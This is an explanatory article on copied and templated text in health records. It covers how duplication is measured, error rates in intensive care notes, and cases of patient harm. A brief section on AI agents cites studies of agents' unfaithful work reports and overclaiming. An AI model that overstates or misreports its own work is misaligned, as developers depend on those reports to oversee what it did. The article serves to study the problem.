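# Copied and templated records: what health record studies show about documentation written by AI agents

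## What is copy-forward, and why do clinicians copy?

Hospitals and clinics keep an electronic record of each patient's care. It contains data, such as test results and prescriptions, and notes, which are separate documents that clinicians write in prose. A progress note is the dated entry a clinician writes about a patient at each visit or on each hospital day. Copy-forward means starting a new note with the whole text of an earlier one and then updating it as needed. Researchers have studied this habit for two decades, and their findings are newly useful now that AI systems draft clinical notes and write records of their own work.

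Progress notes vary, but those from the general medical wards of two University of Washington hospitals are a fair example. In *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021) studied 4,938 notes from these wards, where the bylaws require one every day. A note there gives the reason for admission and what has happened since the day before, then lists problems, allergies, drugs, examination findings and test results. It ends with the assessment and plan, where the doctor says what is wrong and what to do next. This part took up about 500 of the average note's 886 words. Residents (doctors in training) write many of the notes, and a supervising doctor, called the attending physician, completes them with a second signature.

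In a subsample of 250 notes, staff opened each note 16 times on average. Nurses told Payne and colleagues that they read notes to learn the plan for the day and to talk with families. Some of the doctors who write the notes regarded them as billing documents, others as reminders to themselves and others as messages to colleagues.

### How text gets into a note

A clinician can type or dictate every word of a note, but it is quicker to copy and paste text from elsewhere in the record. Some record systems, but not all, also offer copy-forward, which copies an entire earlier note into the new one, including its headings and layout (Corby, Ash and colleagues, *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, 2025).

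Templated text comes from a form or an automatic data import, so the author never types it. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, describes templates that can insert lists from the patient's own record, such as current drugs or recent laboratory results. They can also insert generic sentences, such as physical examination findings, that are the same for every patient until somebody edits them.

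An attestation is a statement, often prewritten, that its signer did or checked something. Supervising doctors in the United States must show that they took part in a resident's care of a patient before they can bill for it, and they use attestations to do this. UVA's *Teaching Physician Documentation* (2024), a guide for doctors at the University of Virginia, lists approved phrases and the codes that produce them. Typing ".att" inserts "I have personally interviewed and examined the patient", followed by sentences stating that the doctor reviewed the resident's findings and plans and agreed with or edited the whole note. According to the American College of Emergency Physicians' *Teaching Physician Guidelines FAQ*, a supervising doctor may use such a shortcut if she adds it personally in a password-protected system, but the documentation is insufficient if she and the resident both use only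 generic text.

An invented example shows how these routes differ. Mrs. Hale, aged 70, enters the hospital on a Monday with an inflamed gallbladder. The resident types her history and her penicillin allergy, pastes in a line from the radiologist's ultrasound report, and writes "will obtain MRI" because a stone may be blocking the bile duct. A template adds her temperature, blood results, and standard examination sentences. On Tuesday the resident copies the note forward and adds "surgeons to operate today". Mrs. Hale has her MRI that morning and her operation that afternoon. On Wednesday the resident copies the note forward again, types one line about the night, and lets the template refresh the numbers. The attending physician visits the bedside and enters the code for her attestation.

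| Text in Wednesday's note | How it got there | Is it right on Wednesday? |
|---|---|---|
| "Allergic to penicillin" | Typing on Monday, then copy-forward | Yes |
| "Gallstones, thickened gallbladder wall" | Copy-paste on Monday, then copy-forward | It was right about Monday's scan; Mrs. Hale no longer has a gallbladder |
| "Will obtain MRI" | Typing on Monday, then copy-forward | No, the result is further down the same note |
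| "Surgeons to operate today" | Typing on Tuesday, then copy-forward | No, they operated on Tuesday |
| Temperature and blood results | Template, data import | Yes |
| "No leg swelling" | Template, standard sentence | Nobody looked |
| "Slept badly, eating a little" | Typing on Wednesday | Yes |
| "I have personally interviewed and examined the patient" | Attestation | Yes |

The lines about the MRI and the surgery are temporal errors, which are statements that were true when first written but are false in the note that repeats them. Both are based on real notes described by Payne and colleagues. One had a plan for surgery "today" when the operation had taken place the day before, and another had "will obtain MRI" in the plan and the results of that MRI elsewhere in the text. The allergy was copied into Wednesday's note in the same way as the outdated plans, and Mrs. Hale would be less safe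 without it.

The attending physician's statement accurately describes her own visit, but if she also agrees with the resident's plan as written, she endorses a plan for an operation that has already happened. UTHealth Houston's *Teaching Physician Attestations* includes a sample statement for a third hospital day in which the doctor agrees with the resident's plan as written, in words that could apply to any patient on the ward. In another sample, the doctor agrees with the resident "except the heart murmur is louder," a detail that comes from examining the patient, and orders a heart scan.

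All these lines may look alike on the screen, so a reader who wanted to sort them would need their provenance, meaning where each piece of text came from, who wrote it and when. If the resident had typed nothing new on Wednesday, the result would have been a cloned note, one that is identical or nearly identical to another note, for the same patient or a different one. Doctors on the Washington wards also commonly kept each old assessment and added the new one to it, so notes grew longer through the stay. Growth through text that adds no new information is called note bloat. Patients can now often read their own notes, and in the qualitative study *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, every patient agreed that note bloat can harm how patients see their notes.

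### Why copying makes sense for the writer

If the resident had refused to copy and had written only Wednesday's news, the note would have been short and accurate, but a night nurse who opened it would have found no diagnosis, allergy or plan. *Beyond Notes* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a dilemma with no good solution. A clinician can write each note as a complete statement of the patient's condition, but most of it will be repetition because most facts about a patient don't change from one day to the next. Or she can record only the updates, and later readers will have to piece the history together from many documents. Most clinicians do some of each, and the resulting charts are repetitive and still seem to have gaps. Whoever writes a note also takes responsibility for everything in it, including the old statements.

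The dilemma comes from the way record software stores text. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, trace it to two assumptions that designers carried over from paper charts: every encounter with a patient requires a new document, and every author writes in a separate one. The record is therefore organized by date and author, and the story of a single illness may be scattered across hundreds of notes. These assumptions caused less trouble on paper, where one envelope could hold an entire chart and a doctor could write a few words knowing that the details were already there.

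Electronic charts are too long for most physicians to read in full. By one estimate, a physician with ten patients in a day would have to review more than 80 pages of text across 691 notes. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) used audit logs from 9,775 follow-up visits at one eye clinic to see which notes doctors opened. The median was one note per visit, and on average the doctors looked at under 3% of the notes available. A writer who expects colleagues to open only one note has good reason to put every lasting fact in the newest one. Each copy makes the record longer and discourages reading, so the next writer has more reason to copy.

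Steinkamp and colleagues looked for the effect of both assumptions in 104 million notes that staff of the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote from 2015 through 2020. Half of all the words were duplicates. About 54% of the duplicate text came from the same author's earlier writing, as expected if each encounter forces a new document. The other 46% came from other people's notes, as expected if colleagues cannot share a document, though some of it may be shared templates. The design would also lead staff to copy most in notes they must keep comprehensive and update every day, and physicians' progress notes and nursing care plans did consist mostly of duplicate text. Notes about single events, such as telephone calls, had much less.

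Avoiding duplication has a drawback, which Steinkamp and colleagues call scatter and measure as the number of notes a clinician must open to find 500 words of new text. That number is at least ten for telephone notes and less than one for the long notes that doctors write at admission. Most kinds of note had either high duplication or high scatter, seldom both, which the authors take as evidence of a partial trade-off. Notes on operations have little of either, because a surgeon describes a finished event once and nobody has to update the account. The trade-off remains for a patient whose condition changes daily, so the authors warn administrators against simply banning duplication. A ban would take away clinicians' main way of keeping old facts in view. The authors would prefer a shared document that clinicians edit in place, with earlier versions still available.

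They call copying a rational response to a badly suited system. Their data fit that explanation, but word counts can't show why someone copied. A careful resident who copies a note to keep an allergy visible produces the same duplicated text as a tired one who wants to go home. The notes also come from a single health system with many trainees, whose habits may differ from those of doctors elsewhere.

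### What clinicians say about copying

In 2023, Corby and colleagues interviewed 22 people at one academic medical center about their reasons for copying. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. The participants were eleven faculty members, seven advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants), two residents or fellows, and two medical students. All had volunteered after answering an earlier survey about copying.

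Some of what the interviewed clinicians said supports the argument from design. Those who treat the same patients for chronic problems reported relying on copied text, while those who mostly see new patients, as in emergency medicine, tended not to use it. One interviewee called copy-forward the backbone of inpatient charting because it keeps a changing team informed. Others valued copying because pasting a radiologist's report avoids the mistakes that come with retyping or dictating it.

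Workload also mattered. Interviewees described copying as "a survival mechanism" and as a way to get home on time, and a faculty member admitted to copying more on busy days. Interviewees also complained about how much content regulators and payers require in a note. Better software might remove the need to restate old facts, but doctors could still have too many patients and too little time to check what they sign.

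All 22 participants said that copying can put errors in notes, and some admitted they had forgotten to update copied text. They also mentioned text ending up in the wrong patient's chart and colleagues' words being reused without credit or checking. Several worried that students may learn to copy text forward before they learn to judge what belongs in a note. Even so, many called the copying tools a "necessary evil", and one faculty member thought trainees could not work without them. Some wanted limits on copying or a visible mark on copied passages. Corby and colleagues describe the strain of relying on a tool one distrusts as moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own standards under pressure.

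The interviews are better evidence of why clinicians copy than of how common each reason is. Participants volunteered, and only two were doctors in training (residents or fellows). The institution had also been discussing whether to restrict or ban copying, which may have made participants more willing to defend it.

### Records that AI systems write

Some interviewees hoped that AI would take over the writing. An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, commands or web pages. A coding agent, for instance, may edit and test a program over several hours with nobody watching.

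Such work leaves several kinds of record. The transcript is a record of the agent's actions and their results, captured automatically by the surrounding software. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), it consists of every tool call, result and message. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did and achieved. Developers rarely follow each step, so this report often becomes their main source on what happened (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*). An unfaithful claim is a statement in the report that the transcript contradicts or does not support.

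A handoff note is a short text an agent writes so that a later session or another agent can continue the work. Liu (2026) explains in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* that agents need such notes when several of them share a job, or when the job outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once. The example in KC and Budathoki's *Handoff Debt* (2026) resembles a progress note. Software fills in the changed files and the latest test result, and the agent adds its understanding of the problem, the work done, the remaining doubts and the next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used such notes to start a fresh agent instead of using compaction, in which the same agent continues from a summary of its earlier conversation.

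An agent that picks up such a note is in much the same position as the resident on Wednesday morning. It has an account of work it did not see, some of which may no longer be true, and it will soon write the next account itself. The main difference is that anyone who doubts an agent's report can compare it with the transcript, an automatic record of each step. Mrs. Hale's doctors have no comparable record of what happened at her bedside.

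## How much of a health record is copied, and how is it measured?

To measure copying, some researchers compare the words of each note with those of earlier notes, which shows how much of the text a reader could have found elsewhere. Others use the record software's logs of how each character entered the note, which show how much the clinician typed. Large American studies found that around half of the text was repeated and less than a third was typed, but these figures can change a lot with the details of the method.

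### Comparing a note with earlier notes

Steinkamp and colleagues used a sliding window of ten words to measure duplication in notes at the University of Pennsylvania. Their program takes words 1 to 10 of a note and looks for the same ten-word sequence in every earlier note about that patient and in the earlier part of the same note. It then checks words 2 to 11, and so on to the end of the note. A word counts as a duplicate if any window containing it has a match. Ten-word sequences seldom match by chance, whereas short stock phrases such as "no acute distress" appear in many notes.

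Suppose a doctor copies a 30-word passage about a blood thinner and changes only word 15, from "started" to "stopped". The passage has 21 overlapping ten-word windows, and the ten that include word 15 no longer match. The other windows still match and cover words 1 to 14 and 16 to 30, so the program counts 29 words as duplicates and one as new. That one word changes whether the patient is on the drug, so a note can be 97% duplicate and still contain important new information.

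Suppose she changes words 10, 20 and 30 instead. Any ten words in a row include one of these, so no window matches. The program counts the whole passage as new, although 27 of its 30 words are copied.

A writer who rewords a passage thoroughly will escape the count in the same way. Steinkamp and colleagues acknowledge that they missed summaries and paraphrases and probably underestimated duplication. The loss may be modest with human authors, since pasting is quicker than rewording. Language models often repeat text by paraphrasing it, so the same program could give a low duplicate rate to an AI-written note that adds nothing to the one before. (They repeat text word for word as well, as *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) found in AI-generated clinical text.)

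A looser rule catches more of the edited copies. *CARE* (2026), a study of AI summaries of hospital records, compares whole sentences. It divides the number of distinct words that two sentences share by the total number of distinct words in both, and counts the later sentence as a repeat if the result is 0.8 or more. If one word changes in a sentence of ten different words, the two versions share nine words out of eleven and score 0.82. If the 30-word passage with every tenth word changed were made up of three such sentences, this rule would count all three as repeats. It would do so even if a changed word reversed the meaning of a sentence, such as "started" becoming "stopped".

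In *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text*, Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) scored the same pairs of consecutive notes in three ways, and the results show how much the choice of rule matters. The notes came from American intensive care records and the records of stroke patients at a London hospital.

| Measure | American notes | British notes |
|---|---|---|
| Matching runs of words | 26% | 32% |
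| Shared words and short phrases (ROUGE) | 43% | 49% |
| Similar meaning, judged by a language model (BERTScore) | 58% | 65% |

The apparent repetition in the same notes more than doubled from the strictest measure to the loosest. When Searle and colleagues rated 70 pairs of notes by hand, their ratings agreed better with ROUGE than with BERTScore, even though BERTScore is based on meaning and can recognize a paraphrase. BERTScore tended to give every pair a high score, perhaps because two notes about one patient, often by one clinician, resemble each other whatever they contain. The notes were also too long for the model that works best with BERTScore, so the researchers used a weaker one. Newer models may well do better.

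### Tracking how each character was entered

Epic Systems' record software, which many American hospitals use, logs where the text of a note came from. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers use these logs. The software puts each character in one of 12 categories according to its source. Researchers then combine the categories into three groups: copied text, templated text (including automatic imports), and direct text, which the note's author typed or dictated. They divide the number of characters in each group by the total to get percentages.

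This method needs no rule about how similar two passages must be. A doctor who pastes 30 words and then changes every tenth one has still pasted the other 27, and the log has a record of it. On the other hand, the log has no information about whether the text is new to a reader. The two methods can therefore give different answers about the same words:

| Text in today's note | Ten-word window | Character tracking |
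|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's assessment, pasted unchanged | Duplicate | Copied |
| Yesterday's assessment, retyped word for word | Duplicate | Direct |
| Yesterday's assessment, reworded by hand | New | Direct |
| Standard examination paragraph that a template inserts every day | Duplicate from the second day | Templated |
| This morning's blood results, imported automatically | Mostly new | Templated |
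| A radiologist's report, pasted for the first time | Duplicate only if the program also searches radiology reports | Copied |

Counting only typed text as new misses imported blood results, which may be the most important new information of the day.

### What the studies found

The study by Steinkamp and colleagues, which found that half of all words were duplicates, is the largest of the studies that compare words. Its notes contain about eight times as many words as English Wikipedia. The study can only approximately separate text copied from the same author from text copied from other people, because its program attributes each copied passage to the most recent note that contains it. If a consultant pastes a resident's paragraph and the resident later copies her own original, the program attributes the resident's copy to the consultant.

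The duplicate share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in those from 2020. Some of this rise probably comes from the study's design. The collection begins in January 2015, so a note from that month had almost no earlier text to match, even if its author had copied it all from a December 2014 note. A note from 2020 could match more than five years of earlier text. Steinkamp and colleagues also found that duplication was higher in records with more notes, leveling off near 60%, as one would expect if matches depend partly on how much earlier text is available.

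Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, largely avoided this problem by comparing each note only with the last one the same author had written about the same patient. They left out notes with no earlier note to compare. In about a million outpatient notes from Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), the median share of repeated text rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. Repetition therefore probably did grow, though more slowly than in the Pennsylvania figures.

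The notes also got longer, with the median rising from 401 words to 642 across 2.7 million notes. If both sets of medians describe a typical note, it gained roughly 185 repeated words and 55 new ones over the decade. Doctors in training wrote notes about 26% longer than their seniors, after adjustment for other factors, but their notes were slightly less repetitive. Doctors who had joined the hospital more recently also tended to write longer notes, and Rule and colleagues could not explain why.

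The researchers also had Epic's logs for 2018, so both methods are available for one institution. On average, authors typed 29.4% of a note's text and copied 14.7%, and templates supplied 55.9%. The copied share is too small to account for a median repetition of 58.8%, so most of the repeated text must have come from templates or from authors retyping the same thing. Copy-paste was a minor source of text in these clinics, though it gets most of the blame for note bloat.

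Hospital notes have a different mix of typed, copied and imported text. Wang and colleagues (2017) examined 23,630 progress notes at the University of California, San Francisco (written over eight months of 2016, according to the AMA's *Copy, paste, repeat*). Note writers had typed 18% of the text by hand and copied 46%, and the software had imported 36%. Residents typed even less, at 11.8%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UCSF Medical Center study*, which also reports the researchers' warning that they studied only one medical center. It makes sense that hospital doctors copy more than doctors who see a patient every few months, because most of the previous day's note still applies.

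Grattan and colleagues tracked this mix in 60,127 notes written from 2017 through 2022 in one intensive care unit, also at OHSU. The median length of residents' notes grew by a fifth, from 9,196 characters to 11,092, or about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. Copied text rose from 42% to 56% of the note, and directly typed text fell from 18% to 9%. By a rough calculation, the amount residents typed fell from about 1,650 characters per note to about 1,000.

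Notes by the attending physicians were much shorter, with a median of 1,922 characters, and hardly changed. Grattan and colleagues give 17% as the copied share for attendings over the whole period, but 5% for both 2017 and 2022. The 17% is probably a mean and the 5% a median, because the shares for the whole period add up to 100%, as means should, and the yearly ones do not. If so, most attendings copied very little, while a few copied a great deal.

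In the logs, residents also relied more on templates on busier days but barely more on copying, although doctors had said in interviews that they copied more when busy. Grattan and colleagues measured how busy a day was by the number of notes a resident had to write, relative to that resident's usual range. On busier days the direct share fell, as the interviews would suggest. The correlation with busyness was 0.23 for the templated share and only 0.07 for the copied share, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

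The researchers checked 173 of the residents' notes for errors and also looked at whose text had been reused. Every note contained copied text, and 46% contained text copied from another author. In 10% of the notes, the entire physical examination was copied from another author.

Notes have also continued to grow in outpatient care. In *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*, Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) used data from 1.7 billion American notes. The average length rose from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023, although new billing rules in 2021 were meant to reduce documentation. About 40% of clinicians shortened their notes. The study comes from Epic's own research group, which has access to far more notes than anyone else but also has an interest in how Epic's product looks.

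*I had not time to make it shorter*, an analysis of 130,079 physicians in early 2021, found that doctors whose notes got shorter had mainly cut copied text (by 18.9%) and templated text (by 17.2%). AI scribes may change the makeup of notes again. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied-forward text in emergency notes written with an AI scribe's help.

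### A newer measurement that combines both methods

Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, describe TRACE, a program that shortens patients' records before they are given to a language model. TRACE starts from Epic's list of the templates and earlier notes that went into each note. The list does not show which characters came from each source, so TRACE compares each source with the finished note and picks out matching stretches of at least 50 characters. The list is also incomplete. For example, it may lack notes from other institutions or from before Epic began to record this information. TRACE therefore also searches all the notes for long sentences and paragraphs that recur. It deletes templated text and keeps only the first copy of each repeated passage.

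Cahoon and colleagues applied TRACE to the full records of 1,000 Stanford patients, which held 435,797 notes written between 1998 and 2025, and it removed 47.3% of the characters. This share varied little with the minimum match length, from 49.0% at 25 characters to 45.1% at 75. More than a fifth of the text that TRACE flagged came from the search for recurring passages alone, so a study that relied only on Epic's list would have missed it.

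They also tested whether the deleted text mattered. In two other groups of patients, TRACE cut the notes by 24% and 31%, and a language model then looked for facts such as a patient's other illnesses. Its average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so most of the deleted text was evidently redundant for that purpose. A doctor or nurse may still need information that the test did not cover.

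### Why the percentages are not directly comparable

These studies counted different things, so their figures don't show that doctors in Oregon repeat themselves more than doctors in Pennsylvania or California.

| Study | Notes | What the authors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkamp and colleagues | All types, 2015–2020 | Words in ten-word matches with any earlier note on the patient | 50.1% |
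| Rule and colleagues | Outpatient, 2018 | Words matching the same author's last note | 58.8% (median) |
| Rule and colleagues | Outpatient, 2018 | Characters the author pasted | 14.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Hospital, 2016 | Characters the author pasted | 46% |
| Grattan and colleagues | Intensive care residents, 2022 | Characters the author pasted | 56% |
| Cahoon and colleagues | All types, 1998–2025 | Characters in templated text and repeat copies | 47.3% |

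Estimates differ most when some studies count the notes that contain copied text and others measure the share of text that is copied. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) lists earlier results ranging from 9% to 78%. The 9% is the share of progress notes in a Veterans Affairs system that had at least 40 consecutive words in common with another note. Under that rule, the 30-word passage about the blood thinner would not count even if the doctor had changed nothing. The 78% is the average share of repeated text in sign-out notes, which doctors write for the colleague who takes over their patients. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) cites a hospital audit in which 92.7% of residents' notes contained copied content, but one pasted line would be enough for a note to count. The two methods can give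 very different results on the same data. In *CARE*, 484 of 500 hospital admissions contained at least one repeated sentence, but only 19.9% of all the sentences were repeats.

The method of averaging can also change the result. Cahoon and colleagues' 47.3% is the share of all the text in their sample, so patients with very long records count for more. The average share per patient was 38.9%.

Studies define "copied" and "templated" differently. Copied text made up 77% of the characters that TRACE flagged, whereas Rule and colleagues found almost four times as much templated text as copied text. The results differ partly because Rule and colleagues counted automatic imports, such as laboratory results, as templated, while TRACE does not flag most imports. When two physicians examined random stretches of the Stanford notes, they classed about 40% of the characters as imported data.

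The share of repeated text also depends on the mix of patients and specialties. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to find sentences that contained no clinically relevant new information, and ran it on the notes of 500 transplant patients. Such sentences made up 68% of the average inpatient note and 61% of the average outpatient note. The share was 75% in pediatrics, 55% in surgery and 46% in radiology. A hospital with many surgeons could therefore have less repetitive notes than a children's hospital, even if doctors in each specialty had the same habits at both.

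Researchers cannot settle which method is right because they have no definitive record of which text is copied and which is new. Zhang and colleagues had four medical students mark the new information in the notes used to develop their program, and the students agreed only 68% of the time. For 7% to 16% of the text that TRACE flagged, Cahoon and colleagues' two physicians could not decide whether an author or a template had produced it. The team didn't try to check how well TRACE detects copying, because two notes can share a few words by chance and nobody can tell afterward which shared words an author pasted.

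## What errors does copying cause, and have patients been harmed?

Copied text in health records often contains errors, and some patients have died or suffered permanent injury after doctors copied old notes without checking them. Nobody knows how often copying contributes to such harm. The most cited estimate, 2.6% of diagnostic errors in primary care, is based on about five cases.

### Errors in intensive care notes

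Grattan and colleagues sorted the errors they found in residents' copied text into three types. An error of omission leaves something out of the note, such as a plan that doesn't mention an antibiotic the patient is receiving. An error of commission contradicts what staff did, such as "continue heparin" when the drug chart shows staff had stopped this blood thinner. A temporal error is an outdated statement, such as "surgeons to operate today" in Mrs. Hale's Wednesday note.

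The researchers randomly picked 15 notes from each month of 2022, for a total of 180, or about 3% of the notes the unit's residents wrote that year. They dropped seven because the patient left intensive care on the day of the note, so they could not tell which team was responsible for any error. In the remaining 173, the record software highlighted the copied text and masked everything else. A single reviewer compared the copied statements with the drug chart, laboratory results, radiology reports, signed orders and consultants' recommendations. The reviewer recorded an error wherever a note disagreed with what these sources showed for the 24 hours before its last revision.

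There were 521 errors, about three per note, and 149 of the 173 notes (86%) had at least one.

| Type | Example from the review | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The drug chart shows an antibiotic every four hours, but the plan doesn't mention it | 320 | 61% |
| Commission | "Holding quetiapine", although the patient was still receiving this sedating drug | 143 | 27% |
| Temporal | An oxygen reading "improved today and stopping dobutamine", although the reading had since fallen and staff had restarted the drug | 58 | 11% |

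Most of the errors (450) were in the assessment and plan. They included 86 in a daily safety checklist, 41 in entries about the ventilator and 25 in accounts of what consultants had recommended. The other 71 errors were in the review of imaging.

Notes with a larger share of copied text had more temporal errors. The correlation was weak (0.22), so differences in the copied share would account for only about 5% of the variation in temporal errors between notes. Temporal errors were also slightly more common later in a patient's stay, with a correlation of 0.15. Omissions and errors of commission, which made up almost nine-tenths of all errors, did not rise with the copied share, the length of the note or the time in hospital.

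The reviewer did not check typed text for comparison, so the study doesn't show that copying more text leads to more omissions or more errors of commission. A resident who typed the whole plan from memory could also forget an antibiotic. Omissions are common in other settings. In *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, the notes left out nearly a third of the discussion points that mattered most for the patient's care, and 4.2% of the documentation was incorrect. The researchers list copying as one possible reason for inaccurate notes, along with interruptions, lack of time and misunderstanding.

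The study also does not rule out copying as a cause of these errors. Every assessment and plan in the sample contained copied text, so there were no copy-free plans for comparison. A copied plan already looks complete, and a resident who starts from one may be less likely to ask what is missing. That effect could be the same whether 45% or 65% of the note is copied, in which case no correlation would appear.

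The split between error types is also less certain than the total. One note contained "no new imaging", copied from a note two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans in the past day. The reviewer counted this as an error of commission, but the statement may well have been true two days earlier, which would make it a temporal error. "Continue heparin" could have a similar history. If many errors of commission began as true statements, outdated text caused more than 11% of the errors. A second reviewer might have classified some errors differently, but the study had only one, so agreement could not be measured. The masking is another possible problem, because a drug that the resident had typed into the plan by hand would have counted as missing if the reviewer never looked beneath the mask.

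Grattan and colleagues think they probably undercounted errors overall. For example, they had nothing to check a patient's reported symptoms against. Patients might have helped with this, since about a fifth of them find mistakes in their own records. But the reviewer may also have wrongly counted some errors where an order changed just after the doctor signed the note. The researchers did not check whether any of the 521 errors affected a patient's care.

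### How outdated statements accumulate

A simple model shows how a little neglect can produce a lot of outdated text. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for any hospital.

Suppose a doctor copies one statement forward every day, such as the dose of a drug. Each day, the dose changes with probability *c*, and the doctor rechecks the statement with probability *r*. Suppose also that a recheck always corrects the statement and that the dose never changes back to the copied value. An outdated statement then stays wrong until the doctor rechecks it.

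For the statement to be stale in today's note, the doctor must have skipped today's recheck, which has probability 1 − *r*. The statement must also have been stale yesterday already or have gone stale today. Therefore:

stale today = (1 − *r*) × [stale yesterday + (1 − stale yesterday) × *c*]

After enough days the probability settles at a fixed level. Setting today's value equal to yesterday's and solving gives that level:

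long-run stale share = (1 − *r*)*c* / (1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*))

Suppose *c* is 0.1, so that the dose changes once in ten days on average, and the first note is correct.

| Number of times copied | Stale if the doctor rechecks half the time (*r* = 0.5) | Stale if the doctor rechecks one time in ten (*r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 22% |
| 5 | 9% | 31% |
| 10 | 9% | 42% |
| Long run | 9% | 47% |

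The share of statements that are stale levels off within days when rechecking is frequent, but is still rising after ten days when rechecking is rare. The continued rise fits the finding that temporal errors were somewhat more common later in a stay. With rare rechecking, each stale statement also stays in the record longer, for an average of ten notes rather than two.

The model also helps explain how 86% of notes can contain an error when most statements in them are right. If a note has ten such statements, each with an independent 9% chance of being stale, the chance that at least one is stale is 61%. That chance approaches 100% as the number of statements grows.

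Real doctors look more often at facts they expect to change, rather than rechecking at random, and someone will usually notice a dramatic change. The model therefore probably overstates how often the day's most urgent facts are stale. It may be more accurate for facts that seem settled. If a fact changes once in a hundred days and the doctor rechecks it one time in ten, the statement will be stale 8% of the time in the long run. The model also leaves out statements that were false from the beginning, which can last even longer because no change in the patient prompts anyone to recheck them.

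### Why correcting one note leaves the others wrong

The model covers a single chain of notes by one author. In a real record, the chain can branch when a consultant or a doctor in another clinic copies the same statement into their own notes. When somebody corrects the newest note in one branch, the error remains in the older notes and the other branches, and the next person who copies from one of those reintroduces it.

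PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a 56-year-old man whose record listed a cesarean section and a hysterectomy. (PSNet is the patient safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.) His wife often came with him to the clinic, and her history had ended up in his record and stayed there for several years. The error was found only because he asked for a copy of his file when he was moving to another state, and a doctor new to the practice looked through it first.

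In his commentary on the case, the physician Scott MacDonald suggests two ways this could have happened. A doctor may have entered the wife's history in the husband's problem list, from which it passed into later notes. Or a doctor may have pasted it from her record into one of the husband's notes and copied that note forward. The correction needed depends on the source. If the error came from the problem list, correcting only the latest note would let it return the next time the list was imported into a note. If it came from an old note, correcting the list would leave the error in every note copied from that one.

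Repetition can also make an error look better supported than it is. A reader who finds the same diagnosis in twenty notes may think that many doctors have confirmed it, when all twenty go back to one misreading. Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, recalls a patient whose record gave a history of "PE". Somebody had written this years earlier to mean "physical examination", but doctors took it to mean pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and ordered a CT scan to look for a second clot.

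Copied errors can also harm patients in other ways. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, a systematic review (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), describes a case in which someone copied a patient's family history of cancer into the list of current problems as cancer. Insurers then accused the patient of withholding information. In another case, a comatose patient's notes continued for five and a half weeks to describe the patient as two days out of surgery. A doctor who believed this began a conversation with the family by mentioning the recent operation, and the family never trusted him again.

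### Cases in which patients were seriously harmed

A second case from PSNet had a much worse outcome. A 38-year-old man came to the hospital after a motorcycle crash. A scan on day 6 showed a little blood or fluid around the spinal cord in his neck but no pressure on the cord, and none of the progress notes mentioned the finding. From day 5 to day 10, the doctors' notes repeated an examination filled in from an earlier note, which included the phrase "moves all extremities". Meanwhile, nurses recorded that he pulled his legs away from a stimulus on day 7 but not on day 8, and on day 9 a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs and that the team was aware. He did not have another scan until day 13. It showed a large collection of blood pressing on the cord. Surgeons operated at once, but six months later he was still almost completely paralyzed below the neck.

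Tsou and colleagues collected three more cases of clinical harm:

- A chemotherapy patient with a previous lung clot was supposed to receive heparin to prevent another. The admission note said so, but nobody ordered the drug. After the patient moved to another service, doctors copied the statement for five days, presumably thinking that the treatment was under way. Shortly after going home, the patient had another clot in the lung.
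- An infant with a fever and a rash had recently traveled to a country where tuberculosis is common. The first note recorded no exposure to the disease, and doctors copied this through further visits for two weeks. By then the child had tuberculous meningitis, which left lasting damage.
- A man left an emergency department with a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and possible heart disease, and with instructions to see his own doctor about a stress test. The doctor failed to diagnose heart disease and copied the same assessment and plan through 12 visits over two years. The patient died of a heart attack, and the doctor was found liable.

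The last of these is probably the best-known death linked to copying. *Preventing copy-and-paste errors in EHRs* (2015), a safety bulletin from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, repeats the case in its 2021 update. The bulletin cites Tsou and colleagues, who took the case from an earlier report, so these accounts all describe the same death.

It is hard to tell how much copying contributed to each outcome. The argument for blaming it is fairly strong in the heparin case. The first mistake was the missing order, but the copied sentence hid it, and a doctor who had to write the plan afresh might have checked the drug chart. The argument is weaker for the heart patient, whose doctor didn't reconsider the patient's condition in two years. He may have copied the plan because he had stopped thinking about it, and he could have retyped it 12 times with the same result.

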